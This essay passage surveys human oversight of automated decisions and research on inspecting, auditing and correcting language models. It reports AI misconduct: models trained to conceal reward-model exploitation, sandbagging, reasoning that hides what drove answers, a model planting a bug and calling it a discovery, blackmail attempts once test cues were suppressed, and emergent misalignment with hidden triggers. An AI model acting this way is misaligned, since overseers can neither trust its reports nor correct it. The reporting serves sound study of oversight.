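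The Act also leaves out systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. It probably would not have covered Robodebt's averaging rule or Horizon. The exclusion makes some sense if written rules are easier to inspect, but neither scandal is evidence that they need less oversight.

An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers fixed-code systems too. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

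A company could try to avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that it only provided the score while the bank made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company would have had to answer for an automated decision. Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, token review by a human is also not enough, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result.

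The SCHUFA test concerns how heavily people rely on a score. It can identify reviewers who approve scores automatically, but a reviewer who often disagrees is not necessarily a good one. The bail judges rejected more than half of the recommendations to detain, yet most of them made the decisions worse.

### Green's critique and the shifting of blame

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. As a result, he says, the policies make flawed systems look acceptable, since a person seems to be there to catch the errors, and they let the agencies and companies responsible shift the blame onto that person.

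The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Gaube and colleagues, who favour human oversight, also warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), researchers told participants that university rules required a person to check an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. If a wrong grade had got through in a real examination, the university could have said that a person had checked it, even though nobody had time to do so properly.

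Fear of blame can also affect when people overrule a system. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright suggests that a mistake is less damaging to judges when they can share responsibility for it with the algorithm.

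Public pressure did not make judges better at using algorithms either. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They went back to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Judges are unlikely to be criticised for following such a recommendation, because nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released.

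There is still a good case for legal duties, because people can't stop a system unless their employer gives them the power to, and employers may have reasons not to. A duty like Article 14's obliges employers to provide a way to stop the system and somebody with the authority to use it. The sub-postmasters had neither. Requiring someone to check each case could also have slowed Robodebt, which had removed that check.

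The power to stop a system is also useful to people who are bad at improving its individual decisions. Most of the bail judges would have done better to follow the algorithm in ordinary cases, but they might still have noticed a fault that made it recommend detaining everyone. Green's pessimism fits the bail results better than the hotline results, where staff prevented some of the harm from a malfunction that nobody had planned for. His criticism is strongest when a government justifies adopting a doubtful system by saying that a person will oversee it.

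### Testing oversight before relying on it

Green wants an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that evidence supports the form of oversight it plans. The public would then review and approve the agency's case. This shifts the burden of proof to the agency. The proposal doesn't simply remove people from these decisions, and a law could still give overseers the power to stop the system.

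An agency could get the evidence as the Dane County trial did, by randomly showing staff the recommendations in some cases and withholding them in others, then comparing the errors. This tests whether the recommendations improve people's decisions, and it can also indicate whether people improve on the recommendations.

A cheaper method is to keep better records. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a medical review, recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* collected similar data by having clinicians diagnose stored images before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. In 1,300 assessments, clinicians corrected 384 initial errors after seeing the suggestion and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones. When the AI disagreed with their first diagnosis,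 they rejected its suggestion 104 times, and their final diagnosis was right in only 33 of those cases. Those cases may have been unusually hard, but a hospital that found this pattern in its own records would have reason to ask for a second opinion whenever a doctor overruled the tool.

Neither method shows whether people would notice a rare malfunction. Airports test this by adding images of weapons to baggage scans and telling the screener straight afterwards that the weapon was not real. A child-welfare agency can't safely add wrong scores to live calls, because one might leave a child in danger. De-Arteaga and colleagues say it would have been unethical to run their study as an experiment. The agency could use old calls with known outcomes instead, though staff who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than usual.

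## Experiments on inspecting trained neural networks

Researchers who study neural networks can see far more than a bail judge, who sees a model's score and perhaps a few of its inputs. They can read every weight, record every intermediate number while the network runs, and rerun the same input with one of those numbers changed. Few accident investigators have had such good access. If it still isn't enough to explain what a learned model is doing, knowing that the model follows its code won't be enough either.

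Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". Its staff and fellows did much of the research on this question, often on Claude models whose weights are not public, so outsiders can check only part of that research.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. These numbers are called *activations*, and a neuron is one position in a list. The obvious way to inspect a network, labeling each neuron with what makes it active, mostly fails for language models because their neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives a common explanation, which is that a model represents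 more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts have to share neurons.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and three concepts to represent. Text about bread raises the first neuron's activation by 5, and text about invoices raises the second's by 5. Text about snow raises the first by 3 and the second by 4. The first neuron responds to both bread and snow, and the second to both invoices and snow, so neither can be labeled with a single concept. But each concept still produces a different pair of activations.

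A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to find such combinations, which researchers call *features*. It turns the activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them at zero, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list. Its training minimises:

*reconstruction error + λ × total strength of the active features*

The researcher chooses λ, which sets how heavily the training penalises using many features at once. If the two neurons read 3 and 4, there are two ways to rebuild them:

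*1 × snow = (3, 4)*

*0.6 × bread + 0.8 × invoices = (3, 0) + (0, 4) = (3, 4)*

Both match the two numbers exactly, but the total strength is 1 for the first and 1.4 for the second, so the autoencoder outputs snow. This is probably right if texts rarely involve many concepts at once. But an invoice from a bakery could produce the same two numbers, and the autoencoder would wrongly output snow.

Somebody also has to label the features, usually by reading the texts that activate each one most strongly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that a label may work well on those texts but fail on others. Even a correct list of features shows only which concepts are present, not how the network gets from them to its answer.

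### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Attribution graphs are meant to fill this gap. *Circuit Tracing* introduced the method, which builds a "replacement model" that imitates the original but is easier to read. Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in 2024. They replaced its neurons with 30 million features and added an error term wherever the imitation differed from the original. Nobody can interpret the error terms, but their size shows how much the explanation leaves out.

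For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how strongly each feature affects the others and the final answer. They delete the weak links and group similar features by hand, which leaves a diagram of the steps from prompt to answer. The diagram describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, they change the same features inside Claude and see whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

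In one test, researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento". This change is good evidence that Claude used Texas as a step, even though the prompt never mentioned it. The diagram also showed a more direct path to "Austin".

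To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated from the numbers' rough sizes that the sum was near 92. The other used only the last digits, with a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, and indicated that the answer ends in 5. Together, these results point to 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it answered that it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph instead contained one path that estimated the rough sum and another that computed the last digit. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to add and to describe addition in separate ways, and that its descriptions imitate those in its training data.

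The false explanation is harmless here because the answer is right. If the model had output 85, an engineer who trusted the explanation would blame a forgotten carry, since 6 + 9 ends in 5 and 3 + 5 is 8, and would try to correct a step that the model doesn't perform. The actual error could be a rough estimate of 89, which would also produce 85 because that is the nearest number ending in 5.

The last-digit feature was also active in text that hardly looks like arithmetic. One example was a citation to volume 36 of a journal. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the publication year was 1959 + 36, or 1995, and the feature helped the model predict it. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that adds 9 and 9, the predicted year became 1998. Adjusting this feature to improve the model's sums could therefore also change its citations.

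Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The researchers chose those prompts, so this fraction doesn't measure how often an inspector could explain a randomly chosen answer. The cases they published are successes, and even those capture only a small part of what the model did. The method also doesn't explain how the model moves information between words.

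### Four teams and a hidden objective

An attribution graph explains an answer that someone has already chosen to examine, but an inspector may need to find a fault that nobody has noticed. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) tested whether people could find such a fault.

Developers often train a language model using a *reward model*, a second model that scores its answers. Marks and colleagues trained a language model on invented documents that described 52 biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited biases left out of this second stage, which suggests that it had learned a general objective of pleasing reward models, not just a set of separate habits.

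Four teams then had three days to investigate the model without knowing what the objective was. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies, and did not find it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual prompts that got the model to reveal more than it would in a normal conversation.

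This is probably the clearest demonstration that people can find a hidden fault in a learned model. It doesn't show that reading the internals is enough, because the three teams with access to them also had documents that described the biases. Only one team had restricted access, so the experiment also can't show how much the extra access helped. But most outsiders who deal with a commercial model are limited in the way the fourth team was, much like the sub-postmasters, who could see Horizon's totals but not the records behind them.

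Auditors did less well in a later study, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). They could not reliably tell which of five models were hiding their abilities, and classified only one correctly in the first phase and two in the second.

Human auditors are scarce and can play such a game only once, so in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the investigator. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and trained them not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

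The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by generating many varied openings for the model to continue. Tools that read or altered the model's internals were less effective, and sparse autoencoders helped little overall. On the models trained most effectively against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with the internal tools than with conversation alone.

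The agent often failed to use the evidence it had. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder found features for programming competitions, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The people who missed the refund defect in *Looks Fine to Me* had a similar problem, because a test could expose the fault only if they first suspected it. In another case, a sparse autoencoder pointed the agent towards AI regulation, and the agent found a hidden bias against regulation in 8 of 16 attempts, up from 1. The agent was a fairly small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, so a skilled person might get more from the same tools.

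Results like these also depend on how researchers make the test models. In *How to train your model organism* (October 2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined two published sets of models with planted behaviours and found that some had lost much of their ability to hold a conversation. They retrained 80 of the models with the same planted behaviours but a gentler method. The *logit lens*, an inspection tool that translates intermediate activations directly into words, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. So a damaged test model can make a tool look worse than it is. A test model can also make a tool look better than it is, because some training methods leave traces in the activations that reveal the planted behaviour, and a real fault that arose by accident might leave no such trace.

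### Reading words the model has not written

The most ambitious recent tool is a refinement of the logit lens called the *Jacobian lens*. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, designed it to find the words that a model's current activations make it more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. Leaving out a rescaling step, the calculation is:

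*word scores = W × J × activations*

J is a table of numbers, calculated once for each layer, that estimates how a small change in that layer's activations would change the model's final layer. The researchers averaged J over a thousand texts so that it reflects the model's general tendencies rather than one passage. W is the table the model uses to turn its final layer into scores for words. An inspector then reads the highest-scoring words.

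Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" scored highly partway through the calculation, although it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, 8. When the researchers replaced the spider pattern with one for "ant", the answer changed to 6. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reports reproducing a small example on an open model, so at least the basic method works outside Anthropic.

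These patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. In another experiment, the researchers showed Claude a Spanish passage and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The processing that continued the text did not depend on the pattern the lens had found, so a fault in that processing might never show up in the word list.

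Gurnee and colleagues also tried the lens on the model that Marks's four teams had investigated. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the 25 highest-scoring words even when the prompt was a simple multiplication. Neither appeared in a comparison model without the hidden objective, and the ordinary logit lens did not show either word. This is promising, but they already knew the objective and had chosen which two words to count. A team that didn't know the objective would have seen these words in a list with "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and would have had to realise that they mattered.

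The same word can also score highly for different reasons. "Fake" did so when Claude Sonnet 4.5 read emails from a contrived test scenario, and when Claude Opus 4.5 read forged search results. It also scored highly when Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in software and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. An alarm set to detect "fake" would go off both when a model recognised a deception and when it committed one. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a list of words doesn't show how the concepts are related.

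The lens was more informative when the researchers used it to change the model. The emails in the test scenario gave Sonnet 4.5 a reason and an opportunity to blackmail an executive, but it did not attempt this in any of 180 trials. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Its good behaviour had therefore depended partly on signs that the situation was a test, and the first 180 trials made it look safer than it was.

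Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that watching these patterns is enough to monitor a model. Watching them could miss a concept that has no single word, and a well-practised behaviour may bypass them, as the continuation in Spanish did.

*Natural-language autoencoders* produce sentences instead of single words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) introduced them. One network turns an activation into an English description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried information about it.

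Experiments can support a description of a neural network's activation without showing that the description is correct. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* considers a description in which the model believes somebody is testing it. The activation might instead record only that the prompt looks artificial, or that its layout resembles a benchmark. The experiments offered in support of the description would give the same results in each case, so they can't show which is true.

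The tool can still be useful for audits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI agents with the tool investigated a deliberately misaligned model better than agents without it, and could succeed without the training data. Marks's teams had not tested the tool without the training data. Anthropic describes a target model with a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, including adding chocolate to every recipe.

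In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Bazzani and Mossing tested the method on harder questions, such as whether a hint had misled a model or whether the model had made something up without saying so. They found ways to reduce the number of false claims in the descriptions. Further training improved results on every test at first but could later make some of them worse. Continuing to train an autoencoder for better reconstructions can apparently make its descriptions less useful to an auditor.

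### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Most of these audits used faults that researchers had put there. In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked at odd behaviour that had arisen by itself. In one case, an open model called Gemma explained a short program containing this calculation:

*random whole number from 0 to (max − 1), plus min*

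With max set to 10 and min set to 2, the result can be anything from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. The names of the settings caused the mistake. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, Gemma made it only once in 30 attempts.

Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of such cases and tested whether tools that read activations help an AI agent predict the effect of a change to the prompt. The tools were sparse autoencoders, natural-language autoencoders and *activation oracles*, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. The agent predicted no better with any of the tools than it did by reading the conversation alone. This result held for two target models and three families of predicting agent, and it did not change when the researchers tried to get more out of the tools.

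The tools usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. When a change altered the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. This is a serious problem for inspection, which requires finding out why a system does something. The agents in the test could only read activations, so the result is not evidence against methods that change them, such as the California swap.

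The researchers found the cause of Gemma's mistake by editing the prompt and counting the results. Fritz Hager found the trigger for the Therac-25's overdoses similarly, by varying what he typed without seeing the code. An AI agent can carry out a complete investigation like this for one or two dollars. This method shows which parts of the input matter, but not what happens inside the model, and Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of their explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Someone also has to notice the odd behaviour before the investigation can begin.

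### What written reasoning offers

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can read this text without special tools or access to the weights. The text is likely to be informative about long tasks because a network has a fixed number of layers. If a problem takes more steps than those layers can perform at once, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

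In 71% of trials of the blackmail scenario, Sonnet 4.5's written reasoning identified the situation as a test. Researchers could see this by reading the reasoning, without the Jacobian lens, but they needed an experiment on the activations to show that this recognition affected the model's behaviour.

A model's written reasoning may leave out something that influenced its answer. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by planting hints in questions and checking whether models mentioned the hints that changed their answers. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes a maths example in which Claude started from the number it was supposed to reach and then worked out steps that led there and would look like a calculation to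 a reader.

Written reasoning is therefore more useful for raising suspicion than for removing it. An overseer who reads a plan to falsify a score has a reason to stop the model, but learns much less from reasoning that contains nothing suspicious, just as a radiologist learns little about missed bleeds from a scan the tool left unmarked.

### Whether explanations help people catch errors

An accurate explanation is useful for oversight only if it helps a person tell right outputs from wrong ones. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this by having about 3,800 people estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw a model that used two facts about each apartment and displayed its whole formula. Others saw models that used more facts or did not show their formulas.

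People who saw the simple formula were better at predicting the model's output. But they were worse at noticing when the model made a large mistake about an unusual apartment, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers thought the extra detail had probably overloaded people and distracted them from the apartment itself. The participants were not property experts and had little at stake.

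Later studies suggest that explanations can also make people more willing to accept an answer, whether or not it is right. Bansal and colleagues found this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). In their experiments, people and an AI system did better together than either did alone, but explanations did not increase the gain. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 clinicians to diagnose hospital patients with the help of AI models, some of them deliberately biased. Advice from the biased models lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the advice came with an image showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops was too small to rule out chance.

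Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations did help in some conditions. Their participants solved mazes with an AI system that was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when an explanation made the suggested answer easy to check. A person can follow a marked route and see whether it runs through a wall much more quickly than they can solve the maze. But a clinician shown a coloured patch on an X-ray still has to make the diagnosis to know whether the patch is in the right place. So an explanation seems most likely to help when checking it takes less work than doing the task.

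None of these experiments gave people attribution graphs or the Jacobian lens. But if features don't help an agent that can read thousands of them predict a model's behaviour, they are unlikely to help a busy clinician much either.

### Rudin's case for models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should stop trying to explain opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use models that are readable from the start. She points out that a separate explanation can't match the original model perfectly, because if it did, nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and the user can't tell which those are.

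People often assume that a readable model must be less accurate. Rudin calls this a myth for data that already come in meaningful categories, such as age or number of previous arrests. Her best-known example predicts that a person will be arrested again within two years if any of these descriptions applies:

- a man aged 18 to 20;
- anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences;
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

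This list was about as accurate on data from Florida as COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose formula is secret. The list also makes errors in the data easier to find. Suppose a clerk has recorded four previous offences for a man of 30 who has only three. His lawyer can see at once that the extra offence changed the prediction, but might not know that the number of previous offences mattered if the formula were secret.

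A few months before Rudin's article appeared, the philosopher Alex John London argued that medicine has long relied on treatments that worked before anyone understood why. In his view, carefully testing a system's accuracy matters more than being able to explain how it works. This is a reasonable standard for deciding whether to adopt a system, but high average accuracy does not help a defendant whose record contains an error.

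Rudin's argument is also harder to apply to images and text, because a single pixel or letter means little by itself. She and her colleagues built networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of training images, so a person can see which parts the network matched. Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) showed that such a network can match parts that look quite different to a person, and that changes people barely notice can alter the match. The user then has to work out why the network matched those parts, which brings back some of the original difficulty of understanding the network.

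Another objection comes from the apartment experiment, where the people with the most readable model were the worst at spotting its large mistakes. Readability may help someone with the time and motivation to check a single case, such as a defendant's lawyer, more than an official who gets hundreds of predictions a week. Readability also doesn't give anyone the authority to act on the mistakes they find. Robodebt's averaging rule was as readable as any model on Rudin's list, but the government took more than four years to abandon it.

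Even so, bail, parole and benefit decisions mostly use data in the kind of categories for which Rudin's case is strongest. An agency can first fit a short list of rules and a complex model to the same records and compare their errors. If the difference is small, the agency has little reason to buy the complex model, which nobody can read.

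## Evidence on correcting neural networks by editing, retraining and withdrawal

People can cross a bad rule out of a short list like Rudin's, but developers need other ways to correct a neural network. From the most precise to the least, they can edit particular weights, train the model further, change its written instructions, return to an earlier version or withdraw it. A precise correction should leave the rest of the model unchanged, but it is harder to confirm than a replacement.

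### Editing one stored fact

GPT-2 XL, an early language model with 1.5 billion weights, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues ran sentences like this one through the model three times each to find out where it stores such facts. In the first run they recorded the model's activations. In the second they added random noise to the numbers representing "Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely. In the third they kept the noise but restored the recorded activations at one layer and one word, to see whether the right answer became more likely again.

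Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations in a middle layer, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. This suggested that the middle layers work like a lookup table, which takes in numbers representing a subject and puts out numbers representing facts about it. The editing method ROME changes the weights of one such layer so that a chosen subject produces a different fact.

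In a much simplified version, a layer receives two numbers, a and b, and scores two cities:

*Seattle = 3a + 3b*

*Paris = 0a + 0b*

The Space Needle arrives as a = 1 and b = 0, so it scores 3 for Seattle and 0 for Paris. To move it to Paris, an editor changes the weights on a:

*Seattle = 0a + 3b*

*Paris = 3a + 0b*

The Space Needle now scores 3 for Paris. A Seattle museum with a = 0 and b = 1 is still placed in Seattle. But a Seattle market with a = 0.8 and b = 0.6 now scores 1.8 for Seattle and 2.4 for Paris, so the edit wrongly places it in Paris too. ROME limits this kind of damage by using Wikipedia text to estimate which inputs are common and choosing the change that disturbs them least.

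Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting 7,500 false facts, one at a time. The false answer became more likely than the true one in almost every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the question. The edits had little effect on related subjects. The right answer was more likely than the false one for 75.4% of them, compared with 78.1% before editing.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" presents ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to repair them. An edit works in only one direction, so changing a model's output about the Space Needle doesn't change its output about Seattle's landmarks, which takes a second edit. The edited model may also generate false details to fit the new fact. After an edit that changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model generated text saying he was known for inventing the first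 vaccine.

### Edits under realistic conditions

Later researchers developed many editing methods and reported success rates of about 96%. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested six of these methods on questions that Llama 2, an open model, had answered wrongly. They counted an edit as a success only if the model then answered correctly in ordinary use. The average success rate was 38.5%, and the rate for ROME was 58.5%.

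Most of the gap came from how earlier studies tested their edits. Their tests replaced each word the model produced with the correct one before it produced the next, so one mistake could not lead to another. They also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one. An edited model that named the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics and then repeated his name over and over would still pass. When Yang and colleagues let a newer Llama model end its own answers, ROME's score fell from 95% to 48%.

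A product in daily use would need many corrections. After 1,000 edits in a row, the average success rate was about 10%, and ROME's was about 0.1%. New edits damaged earlier ones. Fixes to even the worst operating system in Yin's study of faulty fixes succeeded far more often.

An edited model can pass an ordinary test and still be unable to use the new fact sensibly. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an edit that changed the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. The edited model completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but it also gave "English" after "is not". All nine editing methods that Liu and colleagues tried failed this kind of test. The researchers suspect that the edits connect the name to the new word, so that the words between them have little effect.

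Repeated edits can also harm abilities unrelated to the edited facts. *ManiEdit* (2026) reports that two older methods reduced a model's accuracy on general language tasks to nearly zero after 100 edits, while its own method kept accuracy close to the original level for 500. *EngramEdit* (2026) reports that a model kept over 96% of its general score after 5,000 edits. Its method changes only selected entries in a memory for short sequences of words, which may be why it does less harm. Although the developers were testing their own methods in both cases, the results suggest that some of the damage is avoidable.

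Standard tests can miss the damage that editing does to a model. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (Anand, 2026) found that after 1,000 edits, three of five combinations of model and editing method fell to the level of guessing on a general knowledge test, although every edit still counted as a success. In another case, the knowledge score did not change, but the model had become worse at choosing when to rely on a document rather than its memory. The result comes from a single researcher and needs repeating.

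Even a good edit may not last, because developers keep training their models for other purposes. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) found that further training reduced edit success from 93% to 50% in the worst case it tested. Developers would have to retest every earlier correction after each update.

### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to change how a model behaves more generally, but the change can spread much further than they intend. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about factual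 questions and dangerous medical advice among the results. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on secure code did not cause the problem, so the content of the examples mattered, not just the extra training.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) got the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. When a user asked a model trained on bad car maintenance advice for quick ways to make money, it first suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

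The OpenAI team used a sparse autoencoder to compare the model's features before and after this training. From 2.1 million features, they picked ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The strongest was typically active in quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the badly trained models behave better. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes related changes in other models, including stronger features for sarcasm and manipulation.

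Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from the text it first trains on. Training it on bad advice would then strengthen the kind of character who gives such advice, along with that character's other habits. This explanation fits the experiments, though the team acknowledges that it has a limited understanding of how features produce particular behaviours.

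Repairing the model took only 35 training steps on secure code, after which 0.1% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned, but it corrected these answers more fully than the insecure coding that had caused the problem. The model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

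Wang and colleagues also found a possible early warning. The "toxic persona" feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still gave no misaligned answers in their tests. However, they knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for and had only a brief period of training to examine. Finding an unknown fault after months of training would be much harder.

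### Repairs that leave a trigger behind

The repair worked on test questions about general matters such as money and power. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether such a repair holds when a question resembles the original bad training. They took models trained on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models then passed the standard questions but could still misbehave when a prompt contained something that resembled code.

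In a related experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless examples. It gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when they told it to format its answers as Python code. They trained another version of GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user who was bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

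The further training often removed the misbehaviour in ordinary conversations and made it less common even when the trigger was present. But a developer who relied on the standard questions would have thought the fault was gone. Dubiński and colleagues used general conversation for the repair, so they did not show that training on secure code would leave the same trigger.

Repairs to written code can fail too, but an engineer can at least read the new line, such as the one that fixed the Therac-25's counter. Nobody can read the result of fine-tuning like this, so developers have to rely on tests. If a fault remains in one conversation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 typical conversations has about a 90% chance of missing it, while a service that handles a million conversations a day will produce about 100 bad ones. If the fault depends on a cue that none of the test conversations contains,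 running more conversations of the same kind won't reveal it.

### AI agents that correct other models

Finding a good training method takes many attempts, and AI agents can now make those attempts. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten failures in small open models, including deception, flattery, unsupported claims and obeying disguised harmful requests. Each agent had up to 48 hours to read earlier research, propose a method, train the model for about 30 minutes, see the score and try again.

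The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one the training had closed:

*gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)*

A model that refused 60% of disguised harmful requests before training and 80% afterwards would have closed half the gap to 100%. The researchers combined several tests for each failure so that a method that made no progress on even one of them scored zero overall. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

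For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. Methods found on small models also worked on larger ones. In a separate trial, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on an audit of the same ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full training.

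Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, giving them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people had worked on. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best result was picked from about 150. The result is therefore stronger evidence for the value of many quick attempts than for better judgement by the agents.

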